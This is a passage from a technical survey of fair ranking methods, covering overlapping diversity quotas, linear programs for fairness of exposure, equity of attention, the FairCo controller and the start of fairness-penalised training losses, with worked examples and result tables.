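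The guarantee is weak for fairness purposes. With three attributes per person, the guaranteed value is only a fifth of the best possible. The guarantee also allows caps to be doubled, so a cap of five in the first ten places could let all ten come from one group. Celis and colleagues acknowledge this problem for caps near half the places. They expect better results on real data, but Zehlike and colleagues point out that the Celis paper has no experiments. No efficient algorithm can improve the value guarantee by much, since getting within a factor of about Δ/log Δ of the best value is NP-hard.

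### Unfairness inside groups

When groups don't overlap, a limit changes how many members of each group are selected, but each group's best members still come first. This can fail when groups overlap, as they do with quotas for both gender and race. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) give an example in which a committee of four, chosen from twelve candidates, must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race.

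| | White | Black | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The highest-scoring valid committee is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the best men and the best white candidates but leaves out the two best women and the best Black and Asian candidates. G and K each count towards two quotas, which frees a place for B. Choosing a woman instead of a man for either the Black or the Asian place lowers the total by one point, whereas replacing B with C would lower it by two. The committee A, C, E and K scores one point less and includes the best man, woman, white candidate and Black candidate.

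Yang and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. *IGF-Ratio* divides the lowest accepted score in a group by the highest rejected score, with a maximum of 1. In the example, the change of committee raises the women's ratio only from 0.90 to 0.91, because K still gets in ahead of a woman with a much higher score. The men's ratio falls from 1 to 0.93. For each accepted member, *IGF-Aggregated* takes everyone in the group who scored at least as high as that member, and divides the total score of those accepted by the total score of them all. The group's result is the lowest of these values, which rises from 0.32 to 0.40 for women.

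Their remedy keeps the count limits and also requires each group to reach a minimum value on one of these measures. An integer program, an optimisation with yes-or-no variables, then finds the best list. The method first raises the worst-off group's value as far as possible, then the second worst-off group's, and so on. This spreads the unfairness more evenly but does not remove it.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues ranked 5,110 people from a US health survey by their number of medical visits, with proportional limits for eight racial groups and two age groups. Before balancing, some groups scored below 0.1 on both measures. Young people and American Indians did worst, since a young American Indian counted towards two quotas. The count limits alone reduced the total score by 28% to 34%, and balancing reduced it by another 1% to 7%. White people did noticeably worse after balancing on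 the aggregated measure. The slowest programs took a few minutes, so overlapping groups were manageable at this size despite the hardness results.

### Quotas for combinations, and counting people once

Another option is to set minimums for combinations of groups, such as Black women and white women. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study a model in which true ability has the same distribution in every group, but evaluators mark down each disadvantaged group by some factor, so a Black woman's score is reduced by both factors. Separate minimums for women and for Black candidates cannot recover all the true value lost to this bias, and in some cases they reach at most 8/9 of what unbiased selection would achieve. Minimums for each combination, set roughly in proportion to its size, recover almost all the lost value, however strong the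 bias is.

Combinations also don't overlap, so the easier algorithms apply again. The drawback is that the health survey would have 16 groups, and a list of 20 could give most of them only one or two places. The result also depends on the groups having equal true ability, which the data cannot confirm.

India's courts have dealt with overlapping quotas for decades. The country reserves public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and guarantees minimum numbers for groups such as disabled people and, in several states, women. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2021) describes a flaw in a 1995 Supreme Court procedure. When officials adjusted the open places to meet the guarantee for women, they could bring in only women from outside the protected castes and tribes. A higher-scoring woman from a protected caste could therefore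 lose a place to a lower-scoring woman from a more privileged group. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and the court withdrew the procedure in December 2020.

The ruling did not settle whether a disabled woman counts towards both guarantees or only one. Sönmez and Yenmez recommend counting her once, partly because counting her twice makes the problem computationally hard in general. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) finds the rules still ambiguous for people in several such groups, and notes that counting each person once may help more disadvantaged people, though those selected may rank lower on merit. Counting each person once also requires more places. The quotas in the committee example add up to seven, so a committee of four could not meet them this way.

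## Exposure constraints solved by linear programming

No single ordering of the six software engineers gives men and women equal exposure. First place has a weight of 1.000, so the gap is smallest when the group that holds it also takes the last two places. That group's weights then add up to 1.743, while the other group, in places two to four, gets 1.562, which is 10% less. Singh and Joachims therefore look for the best randomised ranking.

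### From orderings to probabilities

Twenty people can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, far too many to give each its own probability. But each item's expected exposure and the ranking's expected DCG depend only on how often each item lands in each position. Singh and Joachims collect these frequencies in a matrix P, where P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears at position j. For 20 people, P has only 400 entries. Each row sums to 1 because each item must appear somewhere, and each column sums to 1 because each position holds one item. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic.

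Let u be the list of relevance values and v the list of position weights. The product Pv gives each item's exposure, and expected DCG is

u′Pv = Σ u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j), over all items i and positions j

Fairness constraints take the form f′Pg = h. Here f has one number per item, which encodes its group and sometimes its relevance. The list g has one number per position, usually the position weight, and h is a single number, usually zero. The task is then to maximise u′Pv over all doubly stochastic matrices that satisfy the constraint. Everything in it is linear in P, so it is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly in polynomial time. (Zehlike and colleagues describe it as an integer program, but the entries of P can be fractions, which makes the problem much easier.)

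For equal exposure, one best solution for the six engineers is this matrix:

| | Place 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A job site can't display a matrix, so it has to turn P back into lists. The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mixture of orderings, and a simple procedure finds one:

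1. Pick an ordering that uses only non-zero entries of P, such as Man 1, Woman 1, Man 2, Woman 2, Man 3, Woman 3.
2. Give that ordering a probability equal to the smallest entry it uses, here 0.5.
3. Subtract this probability from every entry used, and repeat with what remains. Here the remainder is a single ordering, with the woman first in each pair.

Each round reduces at least one entry to zero, so the procedure always ends. For N items, (N − 1)² + 1 orderings are always enough, which is 26 for six people and 9,802 for a hundred. The site then draws one of the orderings for each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search gets the same list and exposure evens out across employers.

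### Three constraints

The simplest constraint, equal average exposure, sets f to 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman, g to the list of position weights, and h to 0. For groups of other sizes, each group's size replaces the 3 in its fraction.

To make exposure proportional to relevance, f also divides by the group's average relevance, which gives 1/(3 × 0.81) for each man and −1/(3 × 0.78) for each woman.

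Singh and Joachims also define a constraint on clicks, which are closer to what the people being ranked care about. A person's expected clicks are their exposure times their relevance. The constraint requires each group's average expected clicks to be proportional to its average relevance, so each entry of f is also multiplied by that person's relevance.

| Constraint | Quantity that must be equal for both groups | Men's value ÷ women's in the sorted list | Best DCG | Loss of DCG |
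| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 2.6473 | |
| Equal exposure | exposure | 1.82 | 2.6361 | 0.42% |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | exposure ÷ relevance | 1.75 | 2.6370 | 0.39% |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | clicks ÷ relevance | 1.82 | 2.6361 | 0.42% |

Singh and Joachims, who use natural logarithms, report a fall from 3.8193 to 3.8031 under equal exposure, which is the same 0.42%. They give the exposure-to-relevance ratio of the sorted list as 1.7483.

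They call the three rules demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact constraints, but the last two terms do not have their legal meanings here. In US law, disparate impact is the unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral. Zehlike and colleagues call "disparate impact" misleading because the law measures this effect as a departure from statistical parity, regardless of relevance, and they would relabel the click rule as a version of the rule on exposure and relevance.

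In practice, the click rule is much closer to equal exposure. Clicks are exposure times relevance, so dividing them by relevance largely leaves exposure. If everyone within a group is equally relevant, relevance cancels completely and the rule requires equal exposure. This is why the two rules have the same DCG to four decimal places in the table.

### The price of equal exposure

The best solution can also be found by sorting. If every woman gets a bonus of 0.03, Woman 1 ties with Man 1, Woman 2 with Man 2, and Woman 3 with Man 3. Randomly putting the men first in the pairs half the time equalises exposure, while doing so 57% of the time makes exposure proportional to relevance.

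By a general property of linear programs, a problem with c fairness constraints has a best solution that mixes at most c + 1 orderings. Two orderings are therefore enough for the rules on exposure and clicks relative to relevance, although Singh and Joachims's software returned three.

In the earlier case where the women's relevance drops to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure reduces DCG by 21.4%. The best ranking with equal exposure stays the same because every woman's relevance has dropped by 0.76, so all such rankings lose the same amount of DCG. The bonus needed to keep the pairs tied rises from 0.03 to 0.79.

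The click rule also has this problem. In the same case, it lowers DCG by 16.5%, and the women still get 88% of the men's average exposure with about a fortieth of the men's relevance. Exposure therefore does not follow merit, even though someone might choose this rule expecting it to.

Singh and Joachims note that the loss can be even larger, with utility under equal exposure approaching zero if one group has all the relevant items and the other group keeps growing. Equal exposure gives the relevant items only the average attention per position, which shrinks as the list gets longer.

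Another experiment applied the three constraints to real ratings of 25 news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another. Without a constraint, the smaller source first appeared at position five. Equal exposure moved its first article up to position one or two, and the solution was almost a fixed list, with randomness only near the top. Exposure was already nearly proportional to relevance, so requiring proportionality had very little effect on DCG. The click rule reduced DCG more than that, but less than equal exposure did. The experiment shows that the method works on real relevance scores, but a single set of articles gives little evidence of how much the constraints usually reduce DCG.

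### When no fair ranking exists

Equal exposure is always possible, because a completely random order achieves it. Such an order also satisfies the click rule, because it makes everyone's clicks proportional to their relevance.

Exposure proportional to relevance can be impossible. With three men and three women, the men's average exposure can be at most 1.82 times the women's, which happens when men take the top three places. If the men's average relevance is 0.81 and the women's is below 0.446, proportionality requires a larger ratio than any ranking can provide. In the low-relevance example, the required ratio is 40.5.

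Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, which can push the less relevant group further down. This would hardly help with logarithmic weights, which give even the last places some attention, because reaching a ratio of 40.5 would mean putting the women beyond place 10¹⁷. If we assume instead that attention stops after the third place, the system can meet any ratio by showing women in the top three less often.

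Another option is to relax the target. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) blends the target with just enough equal exposure to make it achievable. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021), which includes the same linear program in model training, allows each group's exposure to miss its target by up to a set tolerance.

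### Fair on average, unequal in each list

The constraints hold only on average over many draws. In the example, every employer sees a list in which one group gets 25% less exposure than the other, and the coin flip only determines which group. If a company fills one vacancy from one search, equal average exposure doesn't help the applicants the company overlooked.

The gap in each list depends partly on how the system splits P into orderings. The same matrix is also an even mixture of these two lists:

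- Man 1, Woman 1, Woman 2, Man 2, Woman 3, Man 3
- Woman 1, Man 1, Man 2, Woman 2, Man 3, Woman 3

The gap is 15% in each of these. The linear program can't distinguish the two splits because they have the same P, and therefore the same expected utility and exposure. A matrix usually has more than one decomposition (*Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment*, 2026), and finding the one with the fewest orderings is NP-hard (*Combinatorial Privacy*, 2026).

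*Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments* (2026), which concerns assigning objects to people, treats the choice of decomposition as a fairness question of its own. It studies the requirement that no one should envy any particular other person's outcome more than half the time. In rankings, where everyone wants a higher place, this means that neither of two candidates may be above the other in more than half the lists. The requirement only makes sense for candidates who deserve equal treatment, and it can be violated even when their exposure is exactly equal. Suppose a site rotates the six engineers, moving the first person to the end each time. Everyone spends a sixth of the time in each place, yet Man 1 is above Man 2 in five of the six lists.

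Random draws also take time to even out. Kletti and colleagues point out that ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. They replace the draws with a fixed schedule that keeps each ordering's share close to its target throughout. For a fifty-fifty mixture, for example, the two orderings strictly alternate. In their experiments, this brought exposure to its target faster than random draws. "Equity of attention" addresses the separate problem of sharing exposure across a sequence of different queries.

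Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, argue that a fairness rule may have to hold in every list, for example when the law requires it. Their method draws only lists that meet lower and upper limits on each group's count. It picks a permitted combination of counts at random, then a random arrangement of the groups, and fills each group's places with its best members in order. It never compares scores between groups because those scores may be biased.

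Drawing only from lists that meet group constraints guarantees each group's count in every list, but not its exposure. If the top four must have two men and two women, one draw in six puts both men first, and the women then get 43% less exposure than the men. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) also draws only from such lists, but it sets the probabilities to do as well as possible for the worst-off individuals.

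### Who gets the extra exposure

A constraint on group averages does not restrict how exposure is divided within a group, so the linear program gives the most exposure to the most relevant member, however small the difference in relevance. In the equal-exposure solution above, Woman 1's exposure rises from 0.431 to 0.815, accounting for 80% of the women's total gain, while Woman 3's rises only from 0.356 to 0.372. Woman 1's relevance is 0.79 and Woman 3's is 0.77, but Woman 1 now has 2.2 times Woman 3's exposure, up from 1.2 times in the sorted list.

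Zehlike and colleagues raise a related problem with making exposure proportional to a group's average relevance. A strong candidate in a group with a low average can lose exposure because of the other members.

Treating every person as a separate group removes both problems and takes N − 1 constraints. For the six engineers, making each person's exposure proportional to their relevance lowers DCG by 0.7%, compared with 0.4% for the group rules. The click rule is not useful for individuals. A single person's clicks divided by their relevance equal their exposure, so the rule would give everyone the same exposure regardless of relevance, as a random order does.

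Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, question the link between exposure and relevance itself. They see no good reason why exposure should be proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square. They also show that proportional exposure can leave an item worse off than a random order would. In their example, two users each see one of two items:

| | Relevance to user 1 | Relevance to user 2 | Total relevance |
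| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Item B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Proportional exposure gives A 1.3 of the two available views and B 0.7. The most useful way to do this is to show A to user 1 every time, and B to user 2 70% of the time. B's expected benefit is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, whereas choosing between A and B by coin toss for each user would give it 0.35.

Exposure measures how much an item is seen, regardless of who sees it. Saito and Joachims note that a site could give men and women equal exposure while showing men mainly for well-paid jobs and women for badly paid ones. They propose maximising the product of all items' expected benefits, called Nash social welfare, which strongly discourages leaving any item with almost no benefit.

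### Faster solvers

For N items, the linear program has N² unknowns, and splitting its solution into orderings takes even longer than solving it. Kletti and colleagues estimate the total at around N⁵ steps, which is too slow for a large site that has to do this for every query.

Their alternative drops the matrix and works directly with exposures, one number per item. The exposures that some randomised ranking can achieve form a geometric shape they call the *expohedron*, whose corners correspond to the fixed orderings. A target is easy to check because it lies inside the shape whenever its exposures sum to the total attention available and, for every k, its k largest exposures sum to no more than the first k position weights do.

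To turn a target into orderings, the algorithm draws a line from one corner through the target to the boundary of the shape. The target is a weighted average of that corner and the boundary point. The algorithm then repeats this step with the boundary point as the new target, on a face with fewer dimensions, until it reaches a corner. This produces at most N orderings instead of (N − 1)² + 1, in about N² log N steps.

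Kletti and colleagues timed both approaches on a laptop, using queries with fewer than 100 items from two search datasets, TREC and MSLR. The table shows average seconds per query.

| Step | TREC: linear program | TREC: expohedron | MSLR: linear program | MSLR: expohedron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the fair solution | 0.086 | 0.0014 | 2.14 | 0.0018 |
| Splitting it into orderings | 2.26 | 0.074 | 29.2 | 0.54 |

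The expohedron is about 30 times faster on TREC and almost 60 times faster on MSLR. The same geometry also gives the whole trade-off curve, which shows the best utility at each level of fairness. The algorithm starts at the fair target and moves in the direction that raises utility fastest, following the surface of the expohedron until it reaches the sorted list.

The method needs a target for every item and assumes that attention depends only on position. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) extends the method to users whose attention also depends on the items they saw higher in the ranking.

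Group targets were harder. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings*, found an exact geometric method, but its running time grew so quickly that they used it only to check their theory. Their practical version approximates the trade-off curve with arcs on a sphere around the expohedron. On MSLR, its fastest setting computed the curve in 0.56 seconds, while a standard solver took 4.45 seconds to compute 20 points.

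Other methods save time by solving a slightly different problem:

- **Only the visible places.** *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) splits up only the part of the matrix that covers the first k positions, in about k³N² steps.
- **Repeated sorting.** *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) builds the mixture one ordering at a time with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, so there is no matrix to split afterwards. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (2022) does this as requests arrive, adjusting the scores before each sort. Both balance fairness against utility in a single objective instead of imposing a strict constraint.
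- **Rescaling.** The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with a matrix of positive numbers and alternately rescales its rows and columns until they have the right totals. Uehara, Ikeda and colleagues (2024), in *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm*, used it on a graphics processor to maximise Nash social welfare about 1,000 times faster than commercial software.

The rescaling approach has since spread to services such as dating sites, where both sides have to choose each other. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) uses it in place of linear programs over doubly stochastic matrices, which introduces a small approximation error. The original formulation is still in use. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) presents a linear program with a minimum exposure for each group. Its guarantee, like Singh and Joachims's,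 holds only on average over the lists drawn.

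## Equity of attention: sharing exposure over many rankings

Singh and Joachims's linear program evens out exposure over repeated draws for one query. But a rental site answers many queries, and a flat that ranks low for one may rank high for the next. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) therefore track each individual's cumulative exposure across all the lists in which they appear.

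Biega and colleagues propose equity of attention, a rule that gives each individual attention in proportion to relevance. A single list almost never satisfies it, because attention falls with position at a rate unrelated to relevance. They instead apply the rule to totals over a series of lists, and call this amortised fairness because later lists make up for shortfalls in earlier ones.

### Attention received and attention deserved

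For each list, the method scales the position weights so that they add up to 1, and does the same with the relevance scores. An item's relevance is then the share of that list's attention it deserves. Let A(i) be the total attention item i has received so far and R(i) its total relevance. The measure of unfairness is

Σ |A(i) − R(i)|, over all items i

It is zero when every item has received exactly what it deserves, in which case every group has too, however the groups are defined.

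Equality of attention is the special case in which every item counts as equally relevant and so deserves the same attention. Biega and colleagues suggest it for rankings that may be biased in ways nobody can confidently correct. It also suits lists that are not produced in response to a query, such as the candidates on an election information site.

Suppose three items, A, B and C, have relevance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and users look only at the top result. Over ten searches, the items deserve 5, 3 and 2 units of attention. If A always ranks first, it receives all 10 units, and the unfairness, which is the sum of the gaps between attention received and deserved, is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. If A ranks first five times, B three times and C twice, the unfairness is zero.

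A site does not know its future searches, so it has to choose each leader as the search arrives. Choosing whichever leader gives the lowest unfairness at that moment produces this sequence (the fifth search is a tie between A and B):

| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | A | B | C | A | A | B | A | C | B | A |
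| Unfairness so far | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

### The integer program and its quality floor

With more positions, the choice becomes an integer program. As in Celis and colleagues' formulation, X(i, j) is 1 if item i goes to position j and 0 otherwise. The scaled weight of the position is w(j), and r(i) is the item's relevance in the current list. The program minimises

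Σ |A(i) + w(j) − R(i) − r(i)| × X(i, j), over all items i and positions j

with one item in each position and one position for each item. A(i) and R(i) are the totals before the current list. The site sets a quality floor θ (theta) between 0 and 1, and the DCG of the first k places must be at least θ times that of the sorted list. At θ = 0 any order is allowed. At θ = 1 the program can only reorder ties.

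The result in the three-item example depends heavily on the floor. Biega and colleagues use a version of DCG in which an item contributes 2ʳ − 1 instead of r. The contributions are 0.414 for A, 0.231 for B and 0.149 for C, so a list led by B has a quality of 0.56 and a list led by C has 0.36. A floor of 0.8 rules out every swap, and unfairness reaches 10 after ten searches, the same as with no method. A floor of 0.5 lets B lead but not C, and unfairness reaches 4 over the same ten searches.

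The fair rotation has an average quality of 0.74, so a floor of 0.7 on the average would permit the whole rotation. Biega and colleagues mention this alternative, but they impose the floor on each list. This protects every user from a very poor list, but it also shuts out any item whose relevance is too far below the best.

The program has n² yes-or-no variables for n items, or about 15.6 million for the 3,944 Boston listings in the experiments. The method therefore re-ranks only 100 candidates at a time. These always include the k most relevant items, which guarantees that at least one ranking meets the quality floor. The other candidates are the items with the largest shortfalls of attention.

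### When fairness is cheap

Biega and colleagues tested the method under two models of attention. In the first, only the top place gets any. In the second, attention halves with each place and stops after the fifth. They ran it on three artificial sets of 100 individuals, with these results when only the top place counts:

- **Equal relevance.** Fairness costs nothing. Each individual leads once in every 100 lists, and unfairness returns to zero at the end of each cycle.
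- **Relevance falling in a straight line.** There are no ties, so any improvement costs quality. Floors below 0.8 reduced unfairness compared with sorting, but every floor above zero left more of it than the unrestricted method did.
- **Relevance falling exponentially.** With a floor of 0.5 or more, the program could not change the order at all.

The exponential case goes from the hardest to one of the easiest when attention halves with each place, because attention then falls at almost the same rate as relevance. The program needed to reorder the list only occasionally, to give individuals below fifth place a turn in the top five. The amount of reordering that fairness requires therefore depends on how closely the attention and relevance curves match, and on how many items are tied or nearly tied at the top.

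Biega and colleagues ranked Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva (1,728 listings) and Hong Kong (4,529) by guests' overall rating, which varied fairly little between listings, and repeated each ranking 20,000 times. When only the top place received attention and there was no minimum ranking quality, unfairness returned to nearly zero once every n rankings, where n is the number of listings. A typical Boston listing therefore ranked first about five times in 20,000 searches.

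The method did better still when they cycled through seven different ratings, such as cleanliness and location. Listings weak on one rating could catch up on another, and there were more ties at the top. Even a floor of 1, which allows no loss of quality, worked very well.

With some floors, unfairness in the Boston data began to grow steadily after a while because of the candidate filter. The filter picks the listings with the largest shortfalls, but none of these could be ranked first without breaking the floor, so the program put the most relevant listing first every time. This continued until better-rated listings had built up large enough shortfalls to enter the filter, which in one case took until about the 17,000th list.

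The last dataset consisted of about 20,000 queries to StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The people being ranked were those who wrote the answers. The trends were similar, but each person appeared in few lists, so attention took longer to even out.

### FairCo

Equity of attention takes relevance scores as given. Many sites learn relevance from clicks while ranking, so early luck can decide which items stay on top. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news site that ranks 20 articles by number of reads. The first article anyone reads moves to the top, where more people find it, and its lead grows whether or not it is the best.

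Even with correct relevance estimates, sorting by relevance can turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large gap in exposure, as with the six software engineers. Morik and colleagues' algorithm, FairCo, therefore handles relevance estimation and exposure separately. To estimate relevance, it divides each click by the probability that users examine that position. A third of users examine position seven, so a click there counts three times, and if 10% of users click, the estimate is 0.3. The average of these corrected clicks is correct in expectation as long as every item has some chance of being seen.

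For fairness, FairCo divides each group's average exposure so far by its average relevance. The gap between two groups on this ratio is their disparity. FairCo then sorts by

estimated relevance + λ × (number of past lists) × (disparity with the best-treated group)

The best-treated group gets no bonus, while every other group's bonus grows with each list that gives it too little exposure. Engineers call this a proportional controller because the correction is proportional to the error. Each item can also be its own group, which gives individual fairness.

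The example of the six software engineers shows how the rankings settle when relevance is known and λ is 0.01, the value in Morik and colleagues' experiments. Each list sorted by relevance gives the men 0.877 units of exposure per unit of relevance and the women 0.502, so every woman's bonus rises by 0.00375 per list. Woman 1 overtakes Man 3 in the fourth list. From the seventh list, men and women alternate, with a man at the top. The thirteenth list is the first with a woman at the top. After that, the bonus stays near 0.03 and a man ranks first in about 57% of the lists.

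Repeated sorting alone produces the same bonus and the same split as the linear program. The average disparity falls from 0.375 at the start to about 0.03 after 100 lists. Morik and colleagues prove that once the relevance estimates have settled, the disparity shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of lists, however unfair the earlier rankings were.

The proof requires that placing one group entirely above another gives the higher group at least as much exposure per unit of relevance as the lower one. With two groups, this condition fails exactly when the linear program also can't make exposure proportional to relevance. A larger λ speeds up the correction but can make the rankings swing back and forth.

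In simulations with 30 left- and right-leaning news articles and 3,000 readers, FairCo removed most of the unfairness with a small loss of NDCG. It did so even when the first readers all leaned right, which gave right-leaning articles a head start. Solving a linear program for every reader took far more computation, and Morik and colleagues found no evidence that it worked better. FairCo also equalised exposure per unit of relevance among five film studios in a test with 100 films and 10,000 users' ratings. All the clicks were simulated and followed the same model of attention that FairCo assumes.

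FairCo can equalise clicks, rather than exposure, per unit of relevance, but in the film test this sometimes made exposure less fair than before.

### Targets, forecasts and income

Brantley, Fang and colleagues (*Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, 2023) generalise the idea to any target over a period, such as giving local musicians half of all exposure this month. Their system maximises DCG minus a penalty for each target missed at the end of the period. They prove that a controller like FairCo is a special case of a standard online optimisation method, which adjusts each target's weight according to progress so far.

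Such a controller aims for steady progress, which is wasteful when demand varies. To double the exposure of a late-night television channel, it would start promoting the channel in the afternoon. Brantley and colleagues' predictive controller forecasts how much exposure the remaining hours will bring, so it can wait. On television viewing data, it did better than the steady controller. On video recommendations, where demand had no pattern over time, the two performed about the same.

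The value of exposure can also vary over time, as it does for restaurants. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply exposure by the income it brings at that moment and make total income proportional to relevance. Their method, DIDRF, fills each place with the item that most improves a weighted sum of relevance and fairness, given the items already placed above it.

They also tested the methods on plain exposure. The table gives ranking quality as a percentage of the best possible, with each method at its fairest setting. The unfairness figures can be compared only within a column.

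| Method | MQ2008, relevance known: quality | Unfairness | MSLR, relevance learned from clicks: quality | Unfairness (× 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting by relevance | 100% | 115.3 | 51% | 13.5 |
| Random order | 53% | 135.9 | 38% | 5.8 |
| FairCo | 83% | 12.2 | 38% | 4.5 |
| DIDRF | 86% | 11.6 | 40% | 4.3 |

On the small dataset, FairCo removes about nine tenths of the unfairness but loses a sixth of the quality. On the large one, its lists are hardly more useful than random ones, and random order is already much fairer than sorting. The small losses that Morik and colleagues report therefore don't occur in every setting, although a site could choose a milder λ than the one that gives the fairest results. FairCo does run quickly, taking 3.1 seconds on MQ2008 in the income experiments, compared with 2.4 for plain sorting.

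Methods that learn as they go can also be harmed by badly wrong predictions. *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation under Unreliable Advice* (2026) mixes a model's scores with cautious fallback scores and subtracts a penalty for accumulated imbalances in exposure. In tests on film ratings with deliberately misleading predictions, following the model produced extreme exposure gaps. The penalty greatly reduced these gaps with almost no loss of efficiency.

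All these methods need a running record of what everyone has seen, which is sensitive when the lists are personal. In Sun, Pentyala and colleagues' *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023), each user's device solves Biega and colleagues' integer program. Several servers hold the running totals in encrypted pieces and add random noise before passing the totals on. On three real datasets, this method reduced unfairness with no extra loss of ranking quality.

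### Is relevance what people deserve?

Equity of attention treats a relevance score as a measure of how much attention an item deserves. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) call this "a choice of convenience"; Biega was also the first author of the original proposal. Relevance scores were designed to put useful results first for searchers. Job seekers have a different interest, being seen by employers likely to hire them, and it can conflict with usefulness to the searcher.

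Dividing attention in proportion to scores also requires a more meaningful scale than sorting does. Suppose three flats are rated 90, 85 and 80 out of 100. In proportion to these ratings, the flats should get 35%, 33% and 31% of the attention. If hardly any flat scores below 70 and the site counts from there, the shares become 44%, 33% and 22%. Both scales give the same order, so ordinary ranking work provides no reason to prefer one.

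Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega list five conditions a score should meet before it is used to guide fairness: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In their simulations, scores inferred from clicks fell short on the last two, partly because clicks exist only for items near the top.

A site that sets fairness targets to keep its users may meet the targets and still lose users. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies services that match users with each other, points out that exposure proportional to merit keeps people only if it happens to be the amount they need.

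### What totals leave out

Amortised fairness takes longer to reach people who rarely appear in rankings. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) bound how far the attention a person receives can differ from its expected total, E. The chance of missing E by half or more is at most 2e^(−E/10). For E = 100 that is about 0.01%, but for E = 10 it is 74%, which guarantees almost nothing. The number of searches on the site affects the bound only through E.

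A sum over individuals also ignores how unfairness is spread. A total of 4 could mean that one person is 2 units short and another 2 over, or that 40 people are each off by 0.1. Balagopalan and colleagues instead minimise the largest gap for any individual. They compared their program with the original one and with a linear program based on Singh and Joachims's, and measured how much each reduced the worst individual gap:

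| Data | Original program (sum of gaps) | New program (worst gap) | Linear program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, two relevance levels | 82.5% | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| Artificial, continuous relevance | 61.4% | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| FairTREC 2021 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 17.5% |
| rateMDs, ratings of doctors | 28.3% | 69.8% | 3.4% |

The original program performs well on three of the four datasets and much worse on the doctors dataset. It still reduced the sum more than the other method did. The linear program's poor results are partly due to the set-up, which kept the original list whenever the program had no solution.

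On the doctors' data, the original program also made the worst group gap 8% larger while reducing the worst individual gap. A group's gap is the average of its members' gaps, so it cannot exceed the worst individual gap, but it can still grow below that limit.

Adding up attention over many rankings also assumes that attention is always welcome and worth the same in every ranking. A doctor gains nothing from ranking high in a search for bad doctors. In one of Balagopalan and colleagues' artificial datasets, women get attention in four of eight rankings, all for queries with negative connotations. To correct for this, they multiply attention and relevance by a score for the query, which is negative when ranking high does harm. Without this score, rankings often looked fairer than they were, especially between groups.

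A search engine's operator could exploit the same gap on purpose. *UNFair* (De Jonge and Hiemstra, 2023) describes manipulation that the amortised measure doesn't detect. For instance, a site might give one party's newspapers their full share of attention on searches about gardening and none on searches about an election.

Sharing exposure also gives some searchers worse rankings. In the three-item example, perfect fairness over ten searches means that two users see the least relevant item first, in lists with a quality of 0.36. A user who searches only once doesn't get a better list later.

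## Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss

In-processing works during training, unlike the re-ranking methods above. Training searches for the model weights with the lowest loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the relevance labels. The simplest way to build in fairness is to add a second term to the loss that grows as the rankings become less fair.

### ListNet

An item's exposure depends on the other items in the list, so an exposure penalty fits best with a loss that covers whole lists. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, proposed such a loss, called ListNet. It converts scores into top-one probabilities, the chance that each item comes first:

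P(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), over all items j in the list

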